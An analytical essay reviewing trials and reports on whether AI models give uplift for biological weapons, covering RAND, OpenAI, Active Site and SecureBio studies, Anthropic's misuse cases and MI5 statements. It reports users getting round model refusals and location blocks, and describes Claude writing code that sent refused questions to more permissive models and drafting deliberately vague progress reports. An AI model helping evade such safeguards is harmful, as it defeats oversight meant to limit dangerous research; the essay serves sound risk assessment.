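RAND tested whether the language models of summer 2023 would help a non-state group plan a biological attack. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, put participants in cells of three, and each cell played the attackers in one of four scenarios. The cells had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, while two others also had one of two unnamed models. Four experts in biology and four in security scored every plan on a scale from 1 (unworkable)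 to 9 (flawless).

Cells with a model averaged 3.30 and cells without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No cell wrote a plan good enough to carry out.

Although 45 people took part, the main comparison involved only 12 plans, four of them written without a model. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, which leaves room for a moderate benefit. Who was in a cell seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. Two extra cells with little knowledge of biology or of language models scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15, although both had a model. Another extra cell, whose members were skilled at getting past refusals, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to careful reading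 of academic papers. (Its plan also skipped the final round of expert discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

One of the models declined to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines, so RAND measured only the help available with safeguards on. According to Walsh (2024), RAND announced its conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Twelve plans are too few to support such a broad statement. The report itself is more careful and recommends monitoring later models.

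OpenAI published its own trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), the same month. In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university course in biology worked alone on five research tasks, each about a different stage of making and using a biological weapon. Half of each group had GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher.

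OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended partly on how it ran the tests. It made a separate comparison for each measure, task and group. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so it set a stricter threshold than usual. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Conventional tests are designed to limit false alarms, but in a safety test it may be worse to miss a real danger.

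The experts gained more than the students, but the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its refusals.

These two trials were the best evidence available to Peppin and colleagues at the end of 2024. They criticized the small samples, and they knew of no experiment that had tested whether better information from a chatbot led to success at any later stage, such as producing an organism in a laboratory. They called for studies of the whole chain of steps, with proper controls and realistic conditions. They also concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk. Two small trials can't support that conclusion, especially since some participants spent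 their time trying to get past the models' refusals. But they were right that nobody had tested whether better information led to success in the laboratory.

### Into the laboratory

*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Los Alamos National Laboratory had been studying since July 2024 how OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard experiments. The laboratory published a pilot trial in December 2025, by which time it had switched to the o1 model.

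Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The participants had to put a ring of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt the totals were four and three. (The total for the internet group does not add up, because the paper describes one success at the first attempt and only one more at the second.)

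With groups this small, chance would produce a lead of three to one about a quarter of the time. The difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people with o1 had succeeded. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials should concentrate on recording where and why people get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. They did learn useful things this way, for instance that an early version of the set-up kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a government deciding how seriously to take the risk also needs to know the size of the effect, and a trial of ten people is too small to measure it.

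Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or coaching, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

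*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, so they could not choose a more favourable one afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four participants with AI and five without it completed all three.

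| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in cell growing comes close (p = 0.059). Participants with AI succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. That difference is significant by the usual standard, but it was one of several comparisons and the researchers did not adjust for that.

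AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task, and many users could not spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the Active Site interval means

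The main result is weak evidence because so few people succeeded. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Active Site had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 150 participants would have given the trial 90% power to detect that difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group actually succeeded. At that rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

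The trial is weak evidence against a doubling, but fairly good evidence against the large effect that many people expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant ability. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with AI, and the interval implies a range from 15% to 52%.

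The interval includes 1 (no effect) and 2 (a doubling), so the data are consistent with both, but they do not fit every value in the interval equally well. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little, leaving 14.5% for no effect or a negative one. A rough calculation from the interval puts the probability of a doubling or more at about 13%. A doubling or more is therefore about as likely as no benefit, and a smaller gain is more likely than either. "No significant effect" and "1.4 times as likely to succeed" both describe the trial accurately, but either can mislead on its own.

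The 1.42 estimate has weaknesses that the main result does not. The researchers added the pooled analysis afterwards because the success rates were so low. The estimate also applies to a single task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The simple ratio of the two groups' success rates on the core tasks was 0.79. The model's estimate is above 1 because it also draws on the tasks where the AI group did better.

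### A large gain on screen

Eight days after the Active Site paper, Zhang and colleagues published a trial whose results seemed to conflict with it. SecureBio ran the trial jointly with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers. The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025 and compare their answers.

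Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is an odds ratio, like AISI's 4.7. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as many correct answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, repeats the "4.16 times more accurate" wording shortly after describing the Active Site trial, but odds ratios can't be compared directly with Active Site's ratio of success rates. In the cell-growing task, for example, success rates of 69% and 55% give a ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8.

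Even after this correction, the gain on computer-based tests is much larger than the gain in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts averaged about 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. Four of the tests had an expert baseline, and novices with AI outscored experts on all of them except molecular biology.

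These scores come from a narrower sample than the total of 57 participants suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding or planning task each. Collecting many answers makes the estimate more precise for these participants, but ten people is a small sample of novices. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts before, so they may have benefited more from the models than ordinary beginners would.

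On most of the tests, the best models scored higher alone than the novices did with them. This suggests that some of the novices' gain came from passing on a model's answers, and their responses often contained text that a model had apparently written. To that extent, the trial repeats what benchmarks had already shown. It adds to them because people had to decide which answers to trust, and they lost many of the points the models could have given them.

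According to the paper's summary of its finding about safeguards, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. The detailed analysis shows only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty, which could include people who never mentioned the subject.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the two February papers the most rigorous attempts yet to test the risk empirically. The two papers' results are compatible because they measure different steps. A person can find the right answer, or write a workable protocol as in AISI's trial, and still contaminate the cells in the lab.

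The time allowed also matters. Active Site's participants had 156 hours and as many attempts as they liked, so people without AI could eventually find most of what the models had offered on the first day. AI would then save time more than it raised the final success rate, which is roughly what happened with the cells. Similarly, in one long virology planning task in the SecureBio and Scale AI trial, participants received the most important research paper at the start, and those with AI scored slightly lower (53%) than those without it (58%).

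AI can help many more novices write a workable protocol while barely changing how many succeed in the laboratory. Suppose AI raises the share who can write one in a day from 30% to 67%. After eight weeks, the shares might be 80% with the internet alone and 90% with AI. If one in ten of these people can also do the practical work, 8% of the internet group and 9% of the AI group will succeed. A trial with 153 people has almost no chance of detecting that difference.

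### Later trials and the missing experts

The largest trial so far came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in July 2026. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 people write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biology part had 139 participants, who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. Some planned with the internet alone, some with a model Amazon had not yet released, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

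The trial found "material" uplift only for radiological weapons, and the least sign of it for biology. Gupta and colleagues count a gain as material only if it is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounts to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. A model that helped novices write a first draft but did little to improve an existing one would not qualify. The result is good evidence that this model did not transform novices' plans, but the model may still have helped them, and the result may not apply to other companies' models. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which had far fewer participants, found a large difference in planning scores.

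In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small planning trial with novices that compared its new Beam model with Kimi K3. The comparison can show whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available from Kimi K3, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet. The novices did no laboratory work, although Reflection has begun wet-lab trials of more capable models.

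No published trial seems to have compared trained biologists working in a laboratory with and without AI. This is a serious gap, since trained people have manual skills that novices lack and are better able to notice when a model is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, while specialists mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but the evidence so far comes mainly from written tasks.

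METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a post by one of the Active Site trial's senior authors that explains part of the difficulty (METR, 2026). Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. Success is harder to define for making something new than for following an established procedure, and research on dangerous subjects needs closer supervision.

The evidence is therefore less thin than when Peppin and colleagues reviewed it. They found no good evidence that chatbots gave more useful information than the internet. There is now such evidence for 2025 models, at least for biology questions answered on a screen. Their doubts about whether information leads to practical success have held up better. Active Site tested that link directly and found a small gain at most. No trial has followed people through all the steps, including obtaining the materials.

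### What pushes the results up or down

Small trials can err in either direction, but some errors are more likely to be published and noticed than others. A small trial will usually miss a modest effect. When it does find a statistically significant effect, the estimate is often too high, because with so few participants only an unusually large difference reaches significance. A trial that found no significant effect and one that found a large gain could therefore both have been measuring the same moderate effect.

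The difficulty of the task can also hide uplift. At Los Alamos most of the control group eventually succeeded, which left little room for AI to do better than the internet. At Active Site the core tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed, with or without AI. The best task for a trial is one few people can do alone but a fair number could do with help. Researchers can find such tasks only by trying them out first, but Active Site's pilot tests still led it to expect far more successes than it got.

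Model refusals lower the measured uplift, as they did for RAND's participants and OpenAI's students. Active Site avoided much of this problem by using models without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so its result is more relevant to someone who has bypassed such safeguards than to an ordinary customer.

Participants may also get less out of a model than a determined attacker would. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using AI. A photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. It is unclear how much this mattered. Active Site's participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but that estimate is too imprecise to contradict AISI's laboratory studies, which did find a link between use and success.

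Proxy tasks generally make success look easier than it would be in a real attempt. Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, and the virus its participants made is harmless and relatively simple to produce. Participants also did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. So a 5% success rate does not mean that 5% of novices could make a dangerous virus. The effect on the estimate of uplift is less clear. AI might help less with finding a supplier than with following a protocol, or it might help more with planning a long project than with any one task. An attacker could also spend much longer than eight weeks.

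### Industry money and late results

The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded Active Site's trial. Through the forum, AI companies with an interest in the outcome helped pay for it. Staff at six developers, including the three whose models were tested, also helped design and run the trial. According to the paper, the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. However, the forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

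The trial's methods make it unlikely that money from companies that sell the models influenced the null result, although the result is convenient for them. An independent statistician carried out the random assignment, the assessors did not know who had used AI, and the plan and analysis code are public. These safeguards cover how the researchers obtained and reported the result, but they cannot show whether the board would have been equally willing to publish an alarming one.

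The International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, 15 days before the Active Site paper and 23 days before the trial by SecureBio and Scale AI. The report cited an uplift study that had no results yet. This was very probably Active Site's trial, which was also funded by the Frontier Model Forum and had finished collecting data the previous August, though the shared funder does not prove it. Bengio and colleagues therefore lacked the best evidence for their statement that AI might give people substantially more help than the internet, and the best evidence for limiting that statement to work done on a computer.

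It is unclear how much the two trials have influenced official views since then, because neither the US intelligence assessment of March 2026 nor the MI5 speech of October cites sources.

By the time any of these results came out, the models were already ageing.

| Trial | Models tested | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | January 2024 |
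| OpenAI | A version of GPT-4 from June 2023 | January 2024 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | o1, from December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Active Site | Leading models of June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models up to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025 | February 2026 |

Judging by benchmarks, newer models make fewer of the mistakes that held back Active Site's participants. But the trial is a reason not to assume that a better benchmark score produces a similar improvement in the laboratory. Nobody has repeated the trial with the models of late 2026, so its estimate could be well out of date or still roughly right.

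Part of the delay is unavoidable. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while the participants were working. Money was a smaller obstacle. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark, and argues that the main shortage is people who can run such trials well. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing an extra model adds little to the total.

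METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies apply to each new model. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the developer could strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. This works only for models that stay under the developer's control. Developers cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, even if a trial that finishes six months later shows it is dangerous.

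## Company usage records and classified intelligence

Trials with volunteers show what people can do with AI, but not whether anyone outside the trial is trying to make a biological weapon with it. AI companies have some evidence about this from their records of what many customers ask, and intelligence services have some from watching people and governments they consider dangerous. Both publish their conclusions but not the underlying evidence.

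### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is the most detailed company disclosure so far. It covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, mostly for hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. The biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for dual-use research, which could lead to a medicine or vaccine but could also help someone make a weapon. In all five, people had got round the controls meant to keep Claude out of certain countries, and Anthropic banned their accounts.

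Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways its team finds suspicious activity: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and open sources. In the first biology case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' models.

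| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited later write-ups of the research | Blocked the original grant application |
| How a bird flu virus adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses disables the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the proposal was about weakening a virus |
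| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to optimise them as medicines | Helped build both | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. The work in the last two cases was on new compounds, so the classifier let most of it through.

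The published laboratory trials lacked trained people like these scientists, but the scientists' usage records cannot replace a trial. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help in the bird flu case was mainly clerical, but this is a judgement because there was no baseline against which to measure uplift. The grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted in an hour must have saved its user time, but a working virologist could presumably have written one without it. Anthropic does not report whether the application was good or received funding.

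### What the records show about intent

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, or that the cases show an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. In Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, called research of this type at a military institution concerning but said the company did not know whether it was meant for weapons.

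Others drew stronger conclusions. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had read the report before its release, told Volz that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated as fact that researchers had used the models for that purpose. The published cases do not support either statement. The article gives no evidence connecting these scientists to a foreign weapons programme, though Weber may well know a good deal about such programmes.

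Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the physician and journalist Céline Gounder that nobody could determine from the report what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). He said he would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and other evidence that the country has an active programme. He also pointed out that the American military funds infectious disease research to protect its own troops, so a military institute's involvement does not by itself prove offensive work.

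The scientists' efforts to hide are weaker evidence than they first appear. Everyone who uses Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to get round the block, whether they are working on a weapon, a vaccine or a school essay, so evasion barely helps to identify the dangerous users. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, considers the cases compatible with legitimate scientists wanting the same help as their American and European colleagues. The block is harder to use as an explanation for the vague progress reports in the toxin case, because the researcher wanted to keep the toxins' identities out of the reports themselves. But scientists also have ordinary reasons to be secretive about unpublished work.

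Anthropic withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries. This is fair, because it cannot show that they did anything wrong beyond breaking its rules, and naming them could put them in danger. But without these details, nobody outside the company can look up the publication records or funding that Koblentz would use to judge the cases.

### Why nobody can count the cases

The five cases Anthropic reports over nine months do not show how often misuse occurs, because the company describes them as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical. Outsiders cannot see the cases it left out or judge its selection. Four of the five involve a ban or a discovery in May 2026, which may reflect when investigators were looking rather than when scientists were most active.

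Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company does not say how many had that potential, which institutions it included or how it recognised their staff. Without those details, readers cannot use the figure to estimate how common worrying research is, even among the users in the search.

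The selection of cases is also skewed towards people in blocked countries. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its location rules, after its biology classifier had let most of the work through. A scientist doing the same research from a permitted country would have given the company one fewer reason to investigate.

Even a good detection system mostly flags innocent people when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose a million people ask a model advanced biology questions and ten of them plan to cause harm. A system that flags nine of those ten, and one in every thousand of the others, would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Less than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to somebody dangerous. Reading the conversations helps, but a clever user can disguise harmful research, and much ordinary research looks alarming.

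Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms. Some business customers have agreements under which nobody keeps the content of their conversations, and Anthropic acknowledges that the platform in the first case used such a service. Anthropic also cannot see what people ask a competitor's model or an open-weight model running on their own computers, and a user whom Claude refuses may go elsewhere. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of the bans in May.

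OpenAI and Google also publish reports on the misuse of their models, but these have mainly covered hacking, propaganda and fraud. Neither company appears to have released a comparable set of biology cases, and Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish one. OpenAI and Google may have found nothing, searched less thoroughly, or told governments privately. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for publishing but stressed that it had done so voluntarily, according to Gounder.

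Anthropic has an interest in how readers interpret the cases. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for approved users, and its own products are moving in that direction. But it also admits that three of the five projects got past its safeguards, and that Claude wrote much of the code that diverted refused questions to more permissive models. A company writing only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left that out. The report is reasonable evidence that state-linked scientists want to use leading American models for sensitive research, but poor evidence of how many do, and it does not show whether any of them are making weapons.

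### MI5's warning

An intelligence service can look for things that a company cannot see, such as who pays for a laboratory, what it buys and what its staff discuss in private. MI5 gave its latest public view on 13 October 2026, in the annual speech by its director general, Sir Ken McCallum. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, of the ways AI could be misused, McCallum worried most about its potential to change the stakes on existing or new bioweapons, and that this had not happened yet. By contrast, McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

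This claim is more limited than some of the coverage suggested, and it is still hard to interpret. "Has not happened" could mean that MI5 knows of nobody who has tried, that people have tried and failed, or that somebody has asked a chatbot for help and got nothing useful. These possibilities have different implications for policy, and only people with access to the intelligence know which is right.

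The public version of McCallum's warning leaves out most of what a reader would need to assess it. He did not give a probability or a time frame. The phrase "change the stakes", which appears in the title of CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026), could describe a small or a large increase in a severe risk. He also did not say how much of the concern rested on intelligence, or whether MI5's analysts disagreed among themselves. Some of these omissions are due to the format, since the speech also had to cover many other threats, as Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) shows.

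British agencies can publish more than this without exposing their sources. The National Cyber Security Centre's published assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. British analysts have a standard scale that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Readers still cannot tell which kind of source each judgement came from, but they can see the analysts' reasoning and check later whether the forecasts came true. A similar document on AI and biological weapons would be more useful than a few lines in a speech or, as in the American Annual Threat Assessment, a judgement with no citations.

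Agencies usually keep intelligence secret because the details can reveal how they got it. If an agency disclosed that a group had asked about a certain procedure, the group might realize that it has an informer or that somebody is reading its messages. In biology, the details may also be an information hazard. These are good reasons to withhold names, methods and technical details, but weaker reasons to withhold how confident the analysts are or whether they have any intelligence about real attempts.

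### Classified tests of AI models

Governments can also test the models themselves. In a classified test, specialists with security clearances ask questions they could not publish and check the answers against secret information. Such tests are most useful where the important knowledge is secret. Much of the design of nuclear weapons, for example, is classified by law, so a company could not write a realistic test of it alone.

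The US body best placed to do this is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic began working with it in 2024. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, the company describes the partnership but says it does not publish the results.

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI divided the testing among several agencies. It told the NNSA to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks, some of them classified, and the National Security Agency to develop similar tests for hacking. For biology, it relied at first on voluntary, unclassified tests by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). It also asked for a roadmap towards classified tests of chemical and biological risks, and for a pilot project at the Department of Energy, so classified biology testing was still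 only planned when the nuclear work was already under way.

The nuclear work continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That August, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to identify worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. It is much less clear whether the government has run classified tests on biology. Its July 2025 plan gives CAISI a role in national security testing that would allow for them, but no agency appears to have published a result or confirmed which models it has tested.

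Such tests could add to the public ones. Most biological knowledge is in the open literature, but governments know which practical problems past state weapons programmes ran into and which mattered most. Specialists with that knowledge could judge whether a model's advice addresses a real obstacle or merely sounds expert. Outsiders would still have to take the result on trust. A favourable result from the nuclear tests should not reassure anyone about biology, because the obstacles in the two fields are so different.

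### Joining the two kinds of evidence

Governments are better placed to find out most of the facts that Koblentz lists as missing about the Anthropic cases. Seven months before the cases came out, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argued in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that this kind of split in knowledge between companies and governments was itself a danger. Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson is the biosecurity specialist who helped outline the stages of making a biological weapon. They wrote that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to understand what states and terrorist groups are trying to do, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of AI and their data on suspicious users.

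Hersman and Nelson believe that, partly because of this gap, safety work has focused too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states, organised groups and other kinds of weapon. They suggest that someone who explores AI for a chemical attack today might be rehearsing for a biological one, so a company that watches only for pandemic threats could miss an early warning. They propose partnerships in which people with the necessary security clearances can examine classified intelligence and company data together.

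The Anthropic cases support part of this argument, since they involve state-linked scientists rather than lone novices. The company could see what the scientists asked but not what their work was for. Hersman and Nelson are less convincing when they propose that companies have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. They offer no evidence for this, and commercial pressure is at least as likely an explanation. The information gap is also only partial, because Anthropic shares findings with the authorities and counts "intelligence partners" among its sources of leads. But the company decides what to pass on and can only investigate what it notices.

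Closer partnerships might lead scientists to stop using AI for legitimate work on infectious disease if they thought intelligence officers could read their questions. Most of the people whose data was shared would have done nothing wrong. The resulting assessments would also be even harder for outsiders to check. If a government tip leads a company to a suspicious account, and the company's finding then appears in an intelligence assessment, the company and the government have not confirmed the threat independently.

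### One assessment or several

Britain has begun to pool some of its evidence. In his October speech, McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which brings in specialists from AISI, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency. He said its purpose is to "separate the bluster from the realities". In answer to a journalist's question about how the centre would operate, McCallum promised the government "a single version of the truth", according to Constantin, who credits Politico Europe for the quotation. Without the centre, different departments might offer competing views.

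The new AI centre is MI5's third of this kind, after units for terrorism and for threats from hostile states. The terrorism unit, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, sets the national threat level, according to ProtectUK, a British counter-terrorism website. The public can see when the level changes, but not the reasons for a particular level. It is unclear whether the AI centre will publish anything comparable.

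Officials have good reason to produce a single assessment inside government. AISI knows what the models can do, and MI5 knows something about who wants to use them, so neither can estimate the risk well alone. Ministers who receive several conflicting papers may choose the one that suits them, and they will not have time to check the evidence behind each. In an emergency they need an answer quickly.

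A single agreed assessment can hide how uncertain its conclusions are. Departments sometimes disagree because they have different evidence, or because the evidence is weak enough to support several interpretations, and a minister who sees only the agreed text may not learn of the disagreement. An early mistake can also spread to everyone who relies on the assessment. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one unreliable informant.

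Secrecy makes this worse, because outside scientists cannot correct errors they never see. AISI's published findings are also a slightly less useful check on MI5 because AISI takes part in the new centre, so some of the same experts may have contributed to both.

A shared assessment can preserve disagreement. American intelligence agencies can record a dissent in a joint estimate, so readers know who disagreed and why. The new centre could do the same, and state separately how much each judgement depends on model tests, company records and intelligence. This would keep most of the benefit of pooling the evidence. McCallum's phrase suggests that the centre aims for agreement, but one answer to a journalist is weak evidence, and the centre's papers may be more careful.

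### What the absence of an attack shows

McCallum's remark that the feared misuse had not happened fits the public record, which contains no known biological attack that depended on AI. Sceptics can reasonably count this as evidence for their view, but its strength depends on how often biological attacks would happen anyway.

If the annual chance of a serious biological attack was 1% before capable chatbots existed, and AI has doubled it to 2%, the chance of three years without an attack is 94%, compared with 97% if AI had made no difference. Three years without an attack are therefore almost no evidence about whether the risk has doubled. Even if AI had raised the annual chance a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of three years without an attack would be 73%. But a 2023 prediction that AI would raise the annual chance to 50% would now look poor, because it implied only a one-in-eight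 chance of three years without an attack.

The calculation assumes that everyone would know about an attack, which is not certain. In 1984 members of a religious group in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and officials took about a year to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. Failed attempts are even easier to miss. Aum Shinrikyo tried several times in the early 1990s to spread biological agents in Japan, and the authorities learned of these attempts only after the cult's nerve gas attack in 1995. A chatbot's role in an attempt could be harder to discover than the attempt itself, particularly if the user had run an open-weight model at home.

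A period without incidents may also have causes unrelated to what AI can do. Few people want to cause mass death, and those who do may prefer simpler weapons than disease. The police or a company's safeguards may have stopped someone early on. In any of these cases, a model could be very helpful to an attacker even though no one has yet used it to carry out an attack.

Most of the record concerns older models. In 2025, Anthropic was still confident that its models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It lost that confidence only with its newer models. An attack also takes time to prepare. Even if the newest models had immediately raised the chance of an attack to 10% a year, there would be about a 95% chance of no attack in the first six months after their release.

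## Expert workshops, briefings and judgement

Biological attacks are too rare to provide much evidence about the risk, so officials also consult specialists through private briefings, committees, workshops and surveys. They also read companies' summaries of red-teamers' opinions of a model. Specialists can consider factors that no single test covers, such as how hard it is to buy equipment without attracting notice. But outsiders can assess a judgement only if they know who made it and why. Two warnings that reached senior American officials in 2023 came with little of that information.

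### The test tubes and the testimony

In spring 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a box onto the White House grounds to brief officials on what chatbots could teach people about making viruses. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had been testing Claude for Anthropic.

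In *Biological weapons from AI?*, the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) quotes more of the Bloomberg story, which reports that Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely and that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, bought the synthetic DNA for a pathogen that Claude had suggested. However, Dance reports in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt got the instructions from ChatGPT. Both chatbots may have been involved, but neither account includes a transcript that would settle the question.

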